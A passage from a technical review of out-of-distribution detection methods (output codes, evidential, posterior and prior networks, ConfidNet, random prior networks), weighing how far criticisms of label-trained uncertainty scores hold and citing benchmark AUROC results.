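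The argument about features applies fully to output codes. Every bit separates some known classes from others, so no bit is trained to capture what distinguishes a wolf from a dog. The argument about label uncertainty applies less, because an image halfway between two classes can still produce an output close to both codewords.

Evidential networks learn only from class labels, so both arguments apply to them. Posterior networks add a density model, but its input features are also learned from the labels. A prior network trained with outliers is different because its precision has its own training target. It learns whether an input looks more like the training data or like the outliers, which is the right distinction for detecting inputs similar to those outliers. The extra-class experiment is then the relevant objection, because what the network learns may not carry over to other kinds of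 OOD input. The worse results on altered images of known classes may also carry over to prior networks, since Malinin and Gales's digit network flagged digits from another collection as OOD.

Among auxiliary networks, the argument about labels applies most clearly to the confidence branch and ConfidNet, because they learn to predict classification mistakes. It applies to a separate network that sees the image and trains on outliers as much as it does to a prior network. It doesn't apply to random prior networks, but they measure how hard it is to imitate a random network's output for an image, which is also not the same as how unfamiliar the image is.

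The evidence supports much of this criticism, but such detectors can be useful. A score that measures the wrong thing can still rank inputs well if it is usually correlated with the right one. Hofman and colleagues' single classifier separated CIFAR-10 images from far out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.912, and Pearce and colleagues offer a reason in their account of how deep networks filter unfamiliar features.

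The argument about unlimited data also doesn't apply to every model. It applies to Li and colleagues' test, where enough data can determine every weight in a single layer. A more flexible model can stay uncertain far from the data no matter how much data it has, as the random walks in the discussion of random prior networks did at x = 8. On ImageNet, with over a million training images, disagreement among an ensemble's members still detected far inputs better than a single network did (0.820 against 0.779).

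The test of the extra class was harsh because it used only two classes of outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues got better results with more varied ones. The "irreducible" error is irreducible only for linear classifiers that use the last layer's features. A nonlinear detector might do better with the same features, and Abdelzad and colleagues' early-layer detector shows that a classifier's early layers can also contain useful information.
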